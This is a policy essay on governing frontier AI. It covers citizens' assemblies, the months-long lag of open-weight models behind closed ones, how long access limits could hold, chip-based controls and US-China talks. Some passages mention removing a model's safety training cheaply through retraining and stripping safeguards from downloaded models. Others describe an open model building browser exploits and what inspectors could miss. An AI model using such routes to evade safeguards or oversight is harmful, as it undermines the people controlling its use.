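Critics doubt that a randomly chosen group could understand frontier AI. DemocracyNext's *Public deliberation can't be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that experts can say what is possible, but the public has to say what is desirable. Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) describes how, in 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, had to decide whether Harvard could build a gene-splicing laboratory. The city convened a board of residents, including a nurse, a nun and an engineer. After months of hearings, they let the work go ahead under safeguards much like those the scientists had recommended. Biotechnology companies later settled in the city, partly because the rules were known. The Cambridge board is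 good evidence that laypeople can handle a technical dispute, but they were judging one laboratory, using information that anybody could read, and a city council was ready to turn their findings into law.

Speed is a stronger objection. France's climate convention met for about nine months, and Anthropic released three versions of Fable in five months. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* proposes dividing the work. Assemblies would not diagnose technical incidents, which takes specialists, quick decisions and sometimes dangerous information. They could instead set the limits of emergency action in advance and judge afterwards whether officials had stayed within them. This also avoids most of the problem of secrecy, since an assembly needs no exploit code to decide that no emergency order should last more than 30 days without a published reason. Landemore's own answer,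 a quick draft from chatbots, is weaker. She concedes that its legitimacy would be limited, and cites a finding that AI models' values are sometimes more extreme than those of any society surveyed.

Selection is the hardest of the three. If organisers drew 100 people at random worldwide, there would be a 54% chance that none came from Velmora, which has about 0.6% of the world's population. With 1,000 people, that chance would fall to about 0.2%, and the group would probably include around six Velmorans. Most people invited decline, so organisers usually balance the final group by age, sex, education and region, which gives some power to whoever sets those categories. Landemore's first stage would draw from chatbot users, a group that excludes many of the poorest people. She replies that early constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected them. That is true, but women waited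 a long time, and people who had the vote made the correction.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) thinks AI tools could let far larger groups deliberate than the tens or hundreds of people typical so far. But whoever supplied the tools could also shape the summary of the discussion. Tech Policy Press' *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* proposes an American council of 100 representative citizens, who would get three months of training on AI before choosing among written constitutions for AI models. Government and industry experts would prepare the material. The training would address the objection that ordinary citizens know too little about AI, but the experts could use it to steer the council's choice. An assembly could reduce that risk by calling its own witnesses, including the industry's critics.

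Even a well-chosen assembly may have no way to make a government act on its proposals. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy should pay less attention to random selection and more to the lasting publics that shape how people act together. Unlike parties and unions, which can punish a government at the next election or strike, an assembly disbands when its work is done. Ireland's assembly on abortion had an effect because the government held a referendum in 2018. The French president promised to pass on his citizens' convention's proposals unfiltered, but later diluted many of them.

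The founders of an AI board could give the assembly the force it lacks by writing its powers into the treaty. For example, the assembly might review the board's record every two years, and any rule it rejected would lapse unless a double majority of members voted to keep it. Governments would still make the final decision, but they would have to do so in public.

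## Could such a body make its limits hold?

Even a board that every government obeyed could control access only to models that outsiders could not match or copy. Open-weight models, most of the leading ones from Chinese developers, have trailed the best closed models by a few months. Once a developer publishes the weights of a comparable model, anyone the board has refused can download it. A limit on closed models therefore lasts about as long as that gap, unless governments also restrict what developers may publish.

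### How far behind open-weight models are

Open-weight models trail closed models by about three months in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that scores old and new models on one scale. For each open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score to when the open model's weights were published. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 64 days before Kimi's weights were published on 4 November. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the gap had grown to 93 days.

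The answer also depends on the test. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on another Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Fable 5.1 at 53 (Willison 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Artificial Analysis then changed its method, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* gives Kimi 47 and the newer Fable 5.2 65. An earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests probably give the better estimate.

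In cybersecurity, open-weight models are six to seven months behind the best closed models, according to *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI. The study measured the gap with an index built from hacking and security tests. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report the scores in *The Epoch Brief*. The best open-weight model in October, GLM-5.3 from Z.ai (also called Zhipu), scored 160. That put it between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, which was released in March and scored 157, and GPT-5.5, which was released in April and scored 162. The best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

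Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) instead measured the gap between the release dates of open-weight and closed models that performed equally well. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers 70 short tasks and a set of simulated company networks used as tests. The older open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months before it, whereas the gap in 2025 was six to ten months.

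### How long a limit would last

Suppose a board decides on 1 January that only vetted testing firms may use the version of Heron that writes attacks on the waterworks. If downloadable models are six months behind in cybersecurity, by July anyone will be able to download one about as good and strip out its safeguards. The engineers have until then to repair the valve software. After that, the rule mainly restricts people who would not have attacked the waterworks.

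In June, the Commerce Department suspended foreigners' access to Anthropic's Fable 5. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than Fable 5 on Raschka's index, came out 148 days after that model's launch. Foreigners could then download a generally stronger model, though officials were worried mainly about hacking, where open models are further behind.

China's cooperation would lengthen a limit but not make it permanent. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out 175 days after the closed model it matched, compared with 64 days for China's Kimi. If China stopped its developers from publishing their models' weights, a limit on closed models might last six months instead of two. For it to last longer, the United States would have to restrain its own developers too, and the limit would then depend on the next country with a capable laboratory.

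Limits on closed models may also slow the open ones. Some developers train their own models on a closed model's answers, a method called distillation, which becomes harder when fewer people can use the closed model. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October, and that this, together with tighter chip controls, could widen the gap to about nine months. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

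### The argument that restriction backfires

In April 2026 Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argued that restricting open weights without offering a supervised alternative may move the danger instead of reducing it. Some users would turn to tools their employers had banned, and others would depend more on foreign cloud companies or move to suppliers not bound by Western rules. If a board made open models unavailable to the hospital in Velmora, a nurse might paste patients' records into a free chatbot on her phone, where the hospital could not see what happened to them.

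The evidence for this is suggestive. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy Gartner, 69% of 302 cybersecurity leaders suspected or had proof that staff were using prohibited public AI tools. This suggests that people get round bans at work, but the survey did not cover whether they would do so to replace an open-weight model. Gomes also points out that closed models share one of the main weaknesses of open ones, because customers who are allowed to retrain a model can undo its safety training. In one experiment, this cost less than $0.20.

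Gomes would put the controls in the chips. One proposed design seals each chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks how the chip is used. Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- Chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size.
- The most capable models run only on registered machines, so that nobody can start extra copies.
- Chips check in with a supervising authority from time to time, and lose some of their abilities if they miss a check.

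An international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would set the rules, and regional authorities would do much of the checking. Development banks could subsidise these chips for public services in poorer countries. A government that kept breaking the rules could lose its certificate and eventually its place in "governed compute pools", supervised computing power that members share. Gomes mentions the pools only briefly and does not explain who would run them.

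Velmora would do better under this plan than under a ban, because it could adapt a model to its own language and keep its records at home. But the plan would not control models that already run on ordinary computers, and it would take years to cover the large data centres. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the total kept growing at that rate and every new chip carried the device, older chips would make up 40% of the world's computing power after one year and 16% after two. Those chips would still have as much computing power as the whole world had when the rule began, which would be enough to train another model like today's best.

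A device that can restrict a chip remotely could also be used as a political weapon. Gomes accepts this and would require several parties to authorise any restriction, just as arming some nuclear weapons takes more than one person. Governments might still hesitate to buy chips that a foreign committee could slow down.

### Why limit open release all the same

Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, as AISI notes, so delaying publication by even a few months can be useful if defenders use the time to make repairs.

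The title of *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) indicates that Tom Uren, a cybersecurity writer, thinks it is already too late to limit access to AI that can hack. A later test by the evaluation company Vals partly supports his view. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports that in two simulated break-ins, a downloadable DeepSeek model completed 73% of the objectives, against 81% for an OpenAI model that only approved customers can use. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's model.

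But "moot" was too strong in June. CAISI, the US testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models. There is also some evidence that defenders use their head start. According to a summary of a paper reproduced by Mediafax, 13 large American firms that got Mythos Preview in April disclosed about 120% more software flaws than Chinese technology firms, which could not join the programme. The fairer comparison is with 26 large firms outside China, against which the gain was about 40%. Anthropic chose the 13, so some of that gain may reflect how good their security teams already were.

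Attackers use open models too. In a test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users to build working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Defenders can respond by delivering fixes faster, so the risk of hacking becomes a weaker reason to withhold model weights once the main fixes are done, but the risk of help with biological weapons remains a strong one.

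### What inspectors could check

A board can check large physical things and public documents fairly well, but small things that people can copy are much harder to check.

| What the board wants to know | How it could check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Where advanced chips are | Import records, registries and visits | Smuggled chips, and chips sold before the registry began |
| Whether a data centre is training a very large model | Electricity use, visits and signed records from the chips | Work on older chips, or split among several sites |
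| Whether a country has passed the agreed law | Reading the law | Whether officials enforce it, and what secret agencies do |
| What a published model can do | Downloading and testing it | Abilities that someone adds later |
| Whether a company has a stronger unreleased model | Working inside the company | Almost everything, if the company refuses |
| Who has a copy of some weights | No reliable method | Copies on private computers |

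Monitoring designed to detect frontier training runs would not detect the small amount of computing needed to remove a model's safeguards. A board could therefore verify a limit on training new models much more easily than a limit on using or altering existing ones. This favours rules that apply before a model's weights are published, while only one company holds them.

Such rules would still depend on the company's honesty. A laboratory can hold back its best model for months, and Raschka warns that closed developers may have reached his scores earlier with private models.

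### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

A limit on open release needs the cooperation of both the US and Chinese governments, which have committed to little in writing. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits. The passage, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), also promised a channel for reporting AI incidents and another exchange by November. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the channel and the dialogue. Neither government promised to test models, admit inspectors or restrict releases.

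Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", several times the gap that Raschka measured. If he believes this, he has little reason to negotiate for more time.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced on television the next day, was an agreement that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). VOA reported that no written statement from the talks mentioned it. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported that Xi told Trump the two countries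 should keep AI under human control. That aim is broader and vaguer than a rule about military operations, and neither version covers who may use a model.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* found no mention of chips in China's account of the talks. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that the leaders took opposite positions on international rules.

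A wider American lead over China might not make Washington more willing to slow down. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI policy, asked people there how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could do so. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports that nobody had a clear answer and argues that anxiety about China is as much an obstacle as the measured gap. If so, evidence about the gap alone will not persuade Washington to negotiate.

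Chinese developers such as Tang Jie's Zhipu favour wide access, partly because open weights win customers abroad. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before it released the weights. China's proposed export licences could delay such releases without any agreement with the United States, but Chinese officials would decide which foreigners had to wait.

### The American demand for Chinese models

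American companies would also object to a limit on open release. OpenRouter is a service that passes requests to different AI models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) reports that 60% of the requests Americans sent through OpenRouter in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models could cost up to 30 times as much.

On 20 November the Republican chairmen of two House committees called this dependence a security risk. Their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) compares it to reliance on Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress had to spend $5 billion to replace. An AI model is harder to trace than telephone equipment, because companies can adapt it, rename it and build it into other products. The chairmen also cite break-ins at several large South Korean financial institutions this autumn, in which the attacker reportedly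 used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model.

Uren finds the report "a bit handwavy" about the risk to firms that use the models, because any AI system can have hidden flaws. He notes that DoorDash, one of the companies the committees examined, already treats its models' output as untrusted. His criticism is fair for ordinary business use, but it does not rebut the evidence about attackers, who can use Chinese weights whether or not DoorDash does.

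The chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, which would affect buyers in the United States but leave the weights online. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that they also want a national programme to build American open-weight models, with public computing power and "lawful access" to American frontier models for training. Uren supports the idea because American firms will keep choosing Chinese models until they have a good domestic alternative. But if the programme succeeded, it would shorten American open models' six-month lag behind the frontier, and a limit on closed models would then lose its effect sooner, even if China stopped publishing models altogether.
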